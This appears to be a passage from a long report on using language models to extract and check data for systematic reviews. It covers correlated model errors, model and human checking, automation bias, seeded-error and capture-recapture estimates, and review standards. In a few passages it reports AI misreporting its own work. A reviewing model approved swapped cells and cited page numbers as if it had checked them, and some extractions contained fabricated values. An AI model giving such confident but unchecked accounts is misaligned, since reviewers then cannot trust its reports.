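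The 60% in this example comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

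Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using the best model from each of two companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers. A model extracting data from a paper has far more numbers to choose from than a multiple-choice question has options, but usually only a few of them look like the right answer.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Similarly, even if the orthopaedic abstract's figure of 95.1% were right, having one correct answer out of two would be useful only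 if somebody could tell which one it was.

*OpenExtract* (2026) compared two researchers with three models on 150 values from ten health papers. After correction for chance, the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.93, while one researcher's agreement with the two larger models was 0.76 and 0.78. The models tended to agree with each other more than with the researchers. The researchers had discussed what the columns meant, and the prompts couldn't capture all of that discussion, so the models may have misread the same vague definitions in the same way.

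*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* mentions overlapping training data, the shared prompt and faults in the software that reads the PDFs as other possible causes. A column shifted during conversion, for example, would mislead every model that receives the converted text. Giving the second model images of the pages instead removes that common cause, but a vague column definition will still affect both models.

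*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) explains that the best models to combine are accurate and make different mistakes. The models it tested on choosing papers for a review often agreed with each other but weren't very accurate. It also describes including a paper if any model selects it, which finds more of the relevant papers but lets in more irrelevant ones. Applied to extraction, keeping any value that either model finds would recover some omissions but also bring in more wrong values.

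*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* reports that its two models agreed on 90% of nearly 30,000 answers, but states that this doesn't make them equivalent to two independent human extractors.

### A model as reviewer of the finished table

A reviewing model checks the completed table against the papers. Unlike a second extractor, it sees the first answer, so it can approve an entry without working out its own. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in autumn 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used ten sources from a scoping review, which maps the research on a broad topic, in this case health in town planning. Most of the cells contained passages of text.

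The model's review of the original table described the extraction as accurate and included 53 suggested changes, of which the researchers thought 12 might be useful. The researchers then planted errors in the table and prompted the model to compare it carefully with the sources. By their count, it found 2 of 39 errors.

| Planted error | Found |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 0 of 7 |
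| Two columns swapped, and rows swapped between sources | None of the 40 affected cells |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 1 of 4 |

The model marked the swapped cells as correct and cited page numbers for them. The page numbers would probably reassure a reader, but the model had either not compared the cells with the papers or compared them badly. The researchers had given it five documents at a time and asked for everything in one prompt. Checking one cell against one paper at a time might have worked better.

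Models from before 2026 also found few of the errors in other tests, though they were checking papers instead of extraction tables. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reported that the best model found about 21% of 91 real errors from 83 published papers. Each error was serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors planted in 55 computer science manuscripts. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check the numbers and figures against each other.

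One of Alharbi's error types resembles a wrong cell in a table, in which a number in the abstract or introduction was changed to contradict the same quantity in the results. From text alone and without the extra instruction, Pixtral-Large found 36% of these errors and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. A reviewing model can therefore miss almost all of the errors that matter most in extraction, and its general score wouldn't show it.

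In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the models found several errors that the human evaluator had missed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also detected a miscalculated percentage in a published paper, but no model detected a wrong category label in a results table. That label error resembles the swapped columns that Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved, since in both cases the contents looked normal and only the heading was wrong.

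### The 96% result and what it measures

Newer models have done far better on a different kind of planted error. *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, an October 2026 preprint, tested 15 models on three trial manuscripts from a 2008 experiment with 607 human peer reviewers. According to Geekweek, a Polish news site, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the human reviewers found 27%. The weakest model found more than half. On 58 trials published in 2026, most of them too recent to be in the models' training data, the best result was 99%.

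The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. Nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped after finding a good reason to reject the paper. The human figure also depends on which errors are counted. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that each manuscript had nine major and five minor planted errors, and that reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major ones, depending on the manuscript. That is 29% to 33%, so the 27% may include the minor errors.

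The scoring also relied on models. Gomenyuk (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 marked each review against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written it. Both come from Anthropic, which also makes the winning model. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges can overrate other models from the same company, but the judges in their test used their own answers as the key. A fixed key makes such overrating less likely.

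The larger difference is in the task. The 14 types of planted error were faults in how a trial was run or reported, such as a flawed procedure for assigning people to groups. A model could recognise them by comparing the manuscript with what it knew about good trials. To check an extraction table, a model has to compare each cell with a specific place in a specific paper. Knowledge of good trial methods is little help in checking whether mean pain was 34.0 or 39.0. A review of 50 papers with 60 cells each requires 3,000 of these comparisons, and a model that skips some can still write a convincing report.

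The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of manuscripts without planted errors, although some of these faults may have been real weaknesses in the published trials. Suppose a model had the same detection and false-alarm rates when checking individual cells in a table of 1,000, 50 of them wrong. It would find 48 of the errors and also flag between 133 and 276 correct cells. People would then have to check 181 to 324 cells instead of all 1,000.

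Current models would probably catch many of the swaps that Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved in 2024. A review team can test this on its own extraction table by deliberately swapping some columns, time points and groups, then counting how many of the swaps the model finds.

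## How a person checks a value against the paper

If a model enters the knee trial's 6-week mean, 39.0, in the 12-week column, the quotation match and the arithmetic rules both pass it. A person with the paper open can spot the mistake by reading the row label. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* assessed 24 published reviews, compared some of the data with the original trial reports, and found a similar error. In one meta-analysis, the reviewers had swapped the two groups' hospital admissions for heart failure. The pooled risk ratio was 0.73 with the swapped numbers and 0.78 after correction.

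People also miss errors with the paper in front of them. How many they miss depends partly on how they carry out the check.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the checker has the model's row for the knee trial, with a quotation beside each value. A careful check goes roughly like this:

1. Compare the title and authors on the file with the trial named in the row, in case somebody attached the wrong paper.
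2. Read the column's definition and work out what kind of number it calls for before looking at the value.
3. Find the right place through the paper's own headings and tables. Someone who searches for the model's quotation will land on the 6-week line and see 39.0 there.
4. Match the row label and column heading to the cell: the group, outcome, time point, participants counted and unit.
5. Redo any calculation, such as the standard deviation, from the numbers in the paper.
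6. For each "not reported", look for the value in the text, tables, figures and supplementary files.
7. List the paper's groups, time points and outcomes, and see whether the table is missing any that the review needs.
8. Record the result, including the kind of error and the location of the correct value.

The log for the exercise group might look like this:

| Cell | Model's entry | Where the checker looked | Checker's entry | Kind of error |
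|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pain at 12 weeks | 39.0 | Results table, 12-week row | 34.0 | Right number, wrong place |
| Standard deviation | 20.6 | Same row, and number measured | 20.0 | Wrong number (used 106 people) |
| Serious adverse events | Not reported | Text of the results | 3 | Omission |
| Taking opioids at the start | Not reported | Whole article; no supplement exists | Not reported | None |

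Recording the kind of error is useful because errors repeat. If the first ten papers include three standard errors entered as standard deviations, the team should recheck the standard deviations from every paper. The log should also keep the model's original entries, so the team can later calculate how often the model was wrong. It should list correct cells too, so readers can tell them from cells the checker skipped.

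Taking people straight to the source passage doesn't seem to make them more accurate. In *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency*, the odds of an error with the Data Abstraction Assistant's links were 12% higher than with double extraction (95% confidence interval 3% to 22%). They were also 8% higher than with ordinary verification, though that difference could be due to chance. The links do let other people trace values back to the paper.

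### What the paper adds

When a model receives only part of a paper, a person has to check the paper itself to find what is missing. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) describes an extreme case. It reviewed 264 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Parkinson's disease, and an open-weight model did the first extraction. The software took the text of each paper's first 25 pages, kept the part between the methods and the discussion, and cut it off at 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. This extract usually left out the results tables. One of the two reviewers opened every article and checked every field.

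The model also answered questions about each study's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in the study could distort its results. For this it received up to 8,000 characters per paper. Only 64.1% of its answers matched the final ones, and the reviewers could see its answers when they checked, which may have raised that figure. In five cases the file was a different paper, and the reviewers found the right one for four of them.

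Later, Pinto Neto and Pinho had software pull participant numbers from the PDFs and apply a fixed rule for whether each sample was large enough. They tested this on 31 studies. Working blind, the two reviewers agreed with each other on 93.5% of the studies, but with the software on only 64.5% and 71.0%. The software more often recorded a participant count or group size that the article didn't support. The reviewers then reread 71 papers in which a single wrong input would have changed the answer. They changed 29 of the answers, 27 to a stricter rating.

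### What the paper can't settle

If the checker has read the paper carefully and still can't tell from the column's definition whether the knee trial's 12-week mean is 34.0 or 31.0, they should ask the team, because the same question will come up in other papers.

Papers can also leave out what the review needs. In 46 of the Parkinson's studies, the researchers gave only the number of recordings, images or signals, not the number of people. Pinto Neto and Pinho didn't write to them, and left those studies out of their analyses of sample size. The two reviewers also disagreed about what to record when an article didn't mention something. If an article doesn't mention a method, one person may record "not done" and another "no information". A form can prevent this by stating which to use.

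A checker who compares only one cell will approve a number that the paper mislabels. For example, the trialists might report a standard error of 2.0 but call it a standard deviation. Other numbers in the paper may reveal the mistake. If the trialists also gave a 95% confidence interval of 30.1 to 37.9 for the mean, half its width is 3.9, and 3.9 / 1.96 gives a standard error of 2.0. Without such a clue, the checker would have to compare the value with those from other trials or ask the trialists.

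If nobody opened the supplement, "not reported" means only that the value isn't in the main article. The log should list the files the checker read, so that someone can open the others if the value turns out to matter.

### Seeing the answer first

The checker starts with the machine's answer already on the screen. A first number tends to pull later judgements towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a formal definition that covers both following a machine's wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine didn't detect it. Accepting 39.0 is an example of the first, and passing over a missing count of adverse events is an example of the second.

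Automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so results from cockpits or hospitals may not apply to extraction tables. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect among reviewers checking a model's extractions, so the best evidence comes from similar clerical work.

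Survey organisations have faced the same choice between verification and blind re-extraction for decades. Staff turn people's answers into codes, and a second coder checks them. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that coders who saw the original codes missed at least half of the errors. In another task, staff who updated a list of housing units added only 81% of the units missing from it. Checkers who can't see the first answer miss fewer errors, but their work costs more, is harder to organise and contains errors of its own.

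Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, found a smaller gap. They measured how often US government coders miscoded the medical conditions on death certificates. An expert who coded the certificates without seeing earlier answers put the error rate at 4.27%, after an adjustment for her own mistakes. Checkers who saw the codes put it at 3.67%. These checkers knew that others would review their work, and Harris and French doubted that everyday checkers would do as well. Experts who saw the work of two earlier coders put the rate at only 3.05%, so existing answers seem to influence even experts.

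*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to data extraction. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value "according to the AI" for a particular year and type of emission, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, including errors modelled on ones language models had made in an earlier study. They scored participants on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

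| Planted error | Equivalent in the knee trial | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as swapped digits | 43.0 for 34.0 | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or type of emission | 39.0, the 6-week mean | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the written definition | 31.0, if the column requires everyone measured | 31% |

Participants missed nearly a quarter of the wrong-place errors even though they were given the correct table, which a reviewer would also have to find. They had much more trouble with definitions, both accepting wrong values and rejecting correct ones. For example, recognising one correct value required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A reviewer who knows the subject would probably do better, but every review has its own definitions.

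Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say how many of these errors people missed because they saw an answer first. Their best evidence of bias is that people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% nor starting with three wrong values made a meaningful difference, though the wrong values might have been expected to make people more careful.

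The researchers also required half the participants to type the correct value whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer values and missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as an example of automation bias, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the values while another corrects them. In a review, a second person would then have to open the same paper, which may not be worth the time.

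### When to hide the value

Blind re-extraction keeps the first answer from influencing the checker but, like double extraction, takes longer than verification. A team could re-extract blind only the columns where a plausible wrong number is likely, such as outcomes with several time points, and verify the rest. The team could also hide each value on the screen until the checker has found their own answer in the paper. The checker still does most of the work of extraction, but the software can compare the two answers and show only the disagreements.

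Some teams extract the data themselves before looking at the model's output. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a systematic review, two people finished extracting the data independently, then used the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a cross-check. This order kept the model's answers from influencing the first extraction, but saved no time on it.

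### Filled cells and empty ones

A person who checks a model's values one by one may never look for those the model left out. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* with 18 medical students and graduates, who had to mark every medical term in doctors' notes and match it to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In the second stage, most of them received notes in which software had already marked and labelled about three-quarters of the terms.

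Participants with these suggestions found a median of 58% of the terms that the software hadn't marked, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Only three people worked without suggestions at that stage, but a similar difference appeared when participants' results were compared with their own earlier work. On terms of this kind, those with suggestions did 12% worse on average than before, while those without did 4% better. For compound terms, such as "decompensated CHF" (a form of heart failure), the medians were 31% with suggestions and 64% without.

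The participants didn't notice the change. Everyone who had suggestions said the marked terms made it easier to find the others. One wrote that they had double-checked for unmarked parts, but the share of unmarked terms that person found had fallen from 63% to 37%. A checker's assurance that they looked for omissions is therefore weak evidence that they found them.

Participants were better at correcting what was on the screen. The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels, though one accepted 8% and another 58%. These differences were not clearly related to how well people had done the task before. Ten participants accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, as the label for a persistent cough. Some participants saw a flag that marked each label as high or low confidence, but the flags had no noticeable effect.

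Suggestions didn't always save time either. People took a median of 5 seconds to choose a label when the suggestion was right, compared with 7 seconds from scratch. When it was wrong, they were 5 seconds slower on average than those who started from scratch. By these rough figures, suggestions save no time overall if more than about two in seven are wrong.

An extraction form is somewhat safer than a doctor's note, because a cell marked "not reported" at least gives the checker something to check. But if the model leaves out a whole treatment group or time point, the table has no row for it. Levy and colleagues suggest having one person work without the software's suggestions and a second person add anything the software found that the first missed. A review could do something similar with less work by having the checker list the paper's groups, outcomes and time points before opening the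 model's table.

### Measuring the checker with planted errors

A checker who reports 45 errors may have found nearly all the errors in the data or only half. To find out, a team can plant errors that the checker doesn't know about. These are called seeded errors, and the share of them that the checker finds is the detection rate.

Suppose the team puts errors in 40 cells of a large table, keeps a list of the original entries, and gives the table to the checker. The checker finds 30 of the 40 seeded errors, a detection rate of 75%, along with 45 real ones. If the checker is equally good at finding both kinds, the table had about 45 / 0.75 = 60 real errors, and about 15 remain. With only 40 seeded errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%, which would put the total number of real errors between 52 and 75. After the check, the team must restore every changed cell, including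 those the checker missed.

The estimate depends on the seeds resembling the real errors. If all 40 seeds were swapped digits, a checker like the participants in the emissions experiment would find about 82% of them. Those participants caught only 31% of definition errors, so the team would overestimate how many of these the checker had found. Seeds should therefore include numbers from the wrong group or time point, standard errors entered as standard deviations, and real values replaced with "not reported". If the team can plant enough of each kind, it should calculate a separate detection rate for each.

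People may also work more carefully when they expect a test, as the death-certificate checkers probably did. Planting a few errors throughout a long check would at least keep that expectation constant. Levy and colleagues propose telling people whenever they accept a planted error, so that the errors also serve as training.

### Estimating what two checkers both missed

A team can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Two people check the same cells independently, and the team calculates the estimate from the number of confirmed errors each person found and the number both found. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

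Suppose Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Ana found 8 of Ben's 10, so her detection rate is about 80%. If her 12 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 12 / 0.8 = 15. In general,

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors that each person found and *m* is the number they both found. Together, Ana and Ben found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so the estimate is that one remains. Small counts make this imprecise. With 7 errors in common instead of 8, the estimated total would be 17, of which they would have found 15.

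The formula assumes independence, meaning that Ana is equally likely to find an error whether or not Ben found it. This fails when some errors are harder to find than others, because both people tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. For example, a table might have 100 errors, 60 easy and 40 hard, with each checker finding 80% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones. These rates are close to those in the emissions experiment.

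| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the table | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Found by each checker | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Found by both | 38.4 | 3.6 | 42 |

Ana and Ben each found 60 errors, and 42 of these were the same, so the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 42 = 86. They have found 78 different errors between them and would expect about 8 more, but 22 remain. The estimate leaves out errors that neither of them could find, such as a missing value that appears only in a supplement they didn't open. It also falls if they talk to each other during the check, because they then find more of the same errors. If Ana concentrates on outcomes and Ben on study characteristics, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

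Seeing the same model output can also make people's checks less independent. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between them can then overstate the quality of their work. Even people who work blind make the same mistakes. In the death-certificate study, three people coded each certificate independently. When two chose the same code and the third chose another, the expert accepted the majority's code in about 80% of cases and the third person's in 23%, including about 6% in which she accepted both. She therefore accepted only the third person's code in roughly one case in six.

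In most reviews, hard-to-spot errors and shared mistakes are more likely than a deliberate split of the work, so it is safer to treat the two-checker estimate as a minimum. Simple agreement between checkers is even less informative. When Pinto Neto and Pinho rated the same 31 studies blind, their overall risk-of-bias ratings matched for 30 of them, but almost every study in the review was at high risk. On the individual questions behind those ratings, which had five possible answers, they agreed only 52.8% of the time. Many of the differences, such as "no" against "probably no", couldn't have changed a rating.

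### What the standards ask

Having one person verify a model's values doesn't meet Cochrane's rule on double extraction of outcome data as written, because only one person has read the paper and the work isn't independent.

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for reviews, published a joint position statement on AI. According to a summary on the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, reviewers who publish with these organisations may use AI if they can show that it doesn't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. A person must oversee the AI, and reviewers must fully report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements.

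The statement endorses the RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations, which cover reviewers and developers of AI tools. Cochrane quotes several of the recommendations in an account of how it chose AI tools to test in 2026. Under RAISE, a platform that selects studies and extracts data needs a separate assessment for each function. RAISE also treats writing prompts as building an AI tool, so a team that writes its own extraction prompts can't rely on an accuracy figure that someone else obtained with different prompts.

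Cochrane received 48 proposals from developers and picked two tools. It excluded tools that carry out several tasks without human oversight, and gave priority to developers who committed to showing users every automated decision and letting them override it. It had not yet tested how well the oversight in each tool works.

The most specific guidance comes from the Cochrane group that advises on rapid reviews, which shorten or skip some of the usual steps to save time. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) tell review authors not to fully automate any step and to have a human reviewer verify all AI output. A spot check of the model's values would not meet this requirement. Review authors must describe the tools and the planned verification in the protocol. In the published review, they must report what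 each tool did, how much people oversaw it, and the model version and prompts.

The group also encourages using AI after a person has extracted the data. If a team can afford only one human extractor, an AI tool can provide a second check or an independent suggestion. The person reads the paper without seeing the model's answer, and the model is used to flag possible errors. The group acknowledges that human oversight is fallible too. But it doesn't specify whether the person verifying AI output should work blind, whether the check should include empty cells, or what share of errors a checker should find. A team could therefore comply by glancing at each quotation, and miss many of the errors described above.

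### What reviews disclose

Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, examined 188 reviews with a dedicated statement about AI use. In 173 (92%), the authors reported using the tools only for writing, such as proofreading, so at most 15 teams reported any use in the review work itself. Two teams shared their prompts, and two others described in general terms what the model did. The assurances that a person had checked the output were nearly identical across reviews.

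Many of the reviews were also vague about how people had extracted the data:

| Independent extraction by two people | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 64 | 34% |
| Authors stated that they didn't do it | 24 | 13% |
| Not stated | 100 | 53% |

Bastounis and colleagues searched for these reviews in May 2025, before the joint statement, so their results can't show whether teams now follow it. They found the reviews through the disclosure statements, so the sample excludes teams that used a model for extraction without disclosing it. The researchers suspect that actual use is more extensive than reported use. In addition, 70% of the reviews came from journals that Elsevier publishes or supports.

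One researcher extracted the data from all 188 reviews, and four others verified the entries. They had to discuss 45 of the reviews before they agreed on every item. One of the items they disagreed on most often was whether two people had independently extracted the data for a review.

Some teams disclose much more. For *Nanofeatured Titanium Surfaces for Dental Implants*, the reviewers used ChatGPT to help structure their extraction templates and draft text, but didn't let it fill data fields without human verification. They checked the numbers in any AI-assisted content against their extraction sheets and the original PDFs, and kept an audit trail. Pinto Neto and Pinho published their prompts, scripts, model settings and the 6,000-character limit, and disclosed that only one person had verified each study. Readers of that review can work out that the model rarely saw a results table and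 that the numbers depend on one person's reading of each paper.

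## Machine extraction with a human check compared with human-only extraction

The accuracy that matters is that of the finished table, after a person has checked the model's values. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared these checked tables with tables people had made without AI. The study is much larger than the 2023 test of Claude 2 on ten papers, which Gartlehner also led.

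### The study within six reviews

The comparison ran inside six ongoing reviews, on topics from support for bereaved people to nerve blocks after heart and lung surgery. Each review team defined the values it needed. One group extracted them by hand. A second group wrote prompts, had Claude extract the same values, and had a person check the output. The researchers used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the study, all of which Anthropic has since replaced.

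In the human-only group, one investigator extracted the data and another checked them for accuracy and completeness, according to Gartlehner's October 2024 slides about the study. Both groups therefore used verification rather than double extraction, and the main difference was whether a person or Claude produced the first draft.

Adjudicators then compared the two tables without knowing which group had produced which value. The first adjudicator decided whether the values agreed, went back to the paper if they didn't, and recorded which value was wrong and how serious the error was. A second reviewed every disagreement, and a third settled any differences between the first two.

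The six reviews supplied 9,341 values from 63 studies, and the two groups agreed on 77.2% of them.

| | Claude with a human check | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 91.0% (90.4–91.6) | 89.0% (88.3–89.6) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2–2.8) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1) |
| Time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The tables that began with Claude's draft were 2 percentage points more accurate than the human-only tables, but the rates of major errors were too close to show that either method made fewer. A major error was one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected it. The AI-assisted tables had a major error rate of 2.5%, which is about 234 errors, or nearly four per study.

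The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* concluded that using a language model "can improve accuracy of data extraction". The published version is more cautious, saying that AI assistance may be a "viable, more efficient alternative".

### What the human check left behind

The 9.0% error rate is for the table after a person had checked it, so it isn't Claude's own error rate. Calculating how many errors the checker removed would require knowing how many there were before the check.

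In a March 2025 talk, Gartlehner broke the remaining errors down by kind, as a share of all values:

| Kind of error | Claude with a human check | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Value in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated value | 0.8% | 0.5% |

These add up to 8.8% and 9.8%, slightly less than the overall error rates of 9.0% and 11.0%.

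The checker's job included looking for missing values, but about 510 were still missing from the AI-assisted tables, compared with about 610 from the human-only tables. The experiment with doctors' notes in the previous section showed that software's suggestions can make people overlook what the software left out, but here checking Claude's draft left no more gaps than checking a colleague's.

Fabricated values were the only kind of error more common with Claude, at about 75 compared with 47. A checker who looked for these values in the paper should have found nothing to support them, so some of the checking was probably quick or incomplete.

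The precision of 99.2%, or about 1 wrong value in 125, overstates the accuracy of the filled cells. Misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated values together made up 3.3% of all cells, which is too many for a precision of 99.2% under the usual formula. The researchers must have counted most wrong values against sensitivity, as in Gartlehner's 2023 study. The published rates imply roughly 700 correct entries and 33 wrong ones per 1,000 cells. Under the usual formula, precision would be about 700 / 733 = 95.5%, so about 1 in 22 filled cells was wrong.

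The true error rates are probably higher for both groups. The adjudicators checked the paper only when the two groups disagreed, so a mistake that both groups made counted as correct. If both had made the same mistake on another 2% of values, the error rates would be 11% and 13%. The gap would stay the same, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

### Judgement and timing

Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether two values agreed, and how serious an error was, required subjective judgement. The two groups had about 2,130 disagreements but made only about 1,870 errors between them, so neither group was wrong in at least 260 disagreements, which the adjudicators had to tell apart from real errors. The 2-point difference in accuracy amounts to about 187 values, so it would disappear if the adjudicators had wrongly blamed the human-only group in about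 one disagreement in eleven.

Blinding should prevent that kind of bias, but a model's wording can reveal which entries it wrote. The protocol for a similar study, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), gives the example of a cell with a note that the mean age wasn't available and the median is given instead. The team plans to edit out such remarks before adjudication.

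The confidence intervals are also too narrow. Their width matches a simple calculation that treats all 9,341 values as independent, but errors cluster within papers and reviews. When only two of the reviews were complete, Gartlehner reported error rates of 6.5% for human-only extraction and 5.5% for AI-assisted extraction in one review, and 15.4% and 13.6% in the other. Error rates therefore varied far more between reviews than between methods. One review, on counselling to prevent heart disease, later supplied 35% of all the values from seven studies.

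The time saved varied even more. The median times come from Gartlehner's March 2025 talk, and the number of values per study is an average.

| Review | Studies | Values per study | Human-only, minutes | Claude with a human check, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing tobacco use | 7 | 42 | 113 | 45 |
| Care of bereaved people | 20 | 67 | 111 | 83 |
| Preventing mental health disorders in children | 11 | 81 | 173 | 101 |
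| Hospital-acquired infections | 10 | 180 | 111 | 85 |
| Nerve blocks after surgery | 8 | 220 | 60 | 85 |
| Counselling to prevent heart disease | 7 | 466 | 184 | 106 |

The published saving is "a median of 41 minutes per study". It matches the difference between the plain averages of the six medians in each column (125.3 − 84.2 = 41.1), so it may not be a median across the 63 studies. In the nerve-block review, using Claude took 25 minutes longer.

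The researchers also say they had trouble tracking time consistently. People spent about 16 seconds per value in the nerve-block review and 2.7 minutes per value in the tobacco review. Some values are much harder to extract than others, but a tenfold difference suggests the teams may not have been timing the same work.

A faster model wouldn't necessarily save much more time, because most of the remaining time goes into checking. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet study described earlier, extraction took 4.5 minutes per paper and human verification took an hour. A team can shorten verification only by checking faster or checking fewer values.

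### A machine as one of two extractors

Another option is double extraction with a machine in place of the second person. The six-review study shows why this could work. If someone had correctly resolved every disagreement between its two groups, only the errors they shared would have remained. This would have taken a long time, though, since the two tables took a combined 209 minutes per study to produce, before anyone compared them.

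Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested Elicit and GPT-4o in this role on ten papers from each of three diabetes and nutrition reviews. In July 2024 each tool answered three questions per paper, about the participants, the study design and the review's main outcome. The reference standard was the data two people had independently extracted for the original reviews.

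| Result | Elicit | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everything relevant found | 80 | 76 |
| One item missing | 3 | 4 |
| More than one item missing | 3 | 5 |
| Partly or wholly incorrect | 4 | 3 |
| Nothing found | 0 | 2 |
| Total answers | 90 | 90 |

The researchers report a recall of 92% for Elicit and 89% for GPT-4o, but they counted an answer with one missing item as correct. They reason that the human extractor would already have the missing item, so someone would only need to confirm it. That is sensible if the human did find it. If only complete answers count, recall falls to 89% for Elicit and 84% for GPT-4o. On the main outcome, Elicit gave 22 complete answers out of 30 and GPT-4o gave 21.

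The tools gave incorrect data, which the researchers call confabulation, in seven of the 180 answers. Five of those answers included numbers that appeared nowhere in the paper. One of the other two had a real number with the wrong label, and the other had a calculation based on the wrong numbers. The test didn't measure how often the tools would fill a cell that should be empty, because every paper contained the requested information. The researchers didn't penalise the tools for failing to extract values that people had read off graphs.

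GPT-4o and Elicit both went wrong on four of the 90 questions but made the same error on only one, so comparing the tools would have exposed nearly all of their errors. Most of the errors that only GPT-4o made involved running text, while most of those that only Elicit made involved tables. A review that pairs a machine with a person relies on the two making different mistakes. The study couldn't measure how often one person working alone would have made the same error as the machine, because it compared each tool with the final answer that two people had agreed on.

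Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that one person extract the data first and that a second person then settle only the cells where the first person's entry differs from the machine's. The second person does less work than in double extraction, but never looks at cells where the two entries match.

Another evaluation, *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, reports that GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of the data and made errors in 5.2%. It concludes that GPT-4o can be a second reviewer because agreement was above 80%. High agreement is a poor test for this role because a program that copied the first reviewer's answers would always agree and expose no errors. A better measure would be the share of the first reviewer's errors that the machine's answers reveal.

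*Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) provides the most relevant data because it scored both Elicit and human reviewers against an agreed set of answers. It used 602 values from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit got 81.4% right and the human reviewers got 86.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

That doesn't show the two were equally accurate. If all 602 values were independent, a gap of 5.3 points would be statistically significant, so the researchers probably allowed for clustering within studies or used a different kind of test. With only 43 studies, a real difference of several points could easily go undetected.

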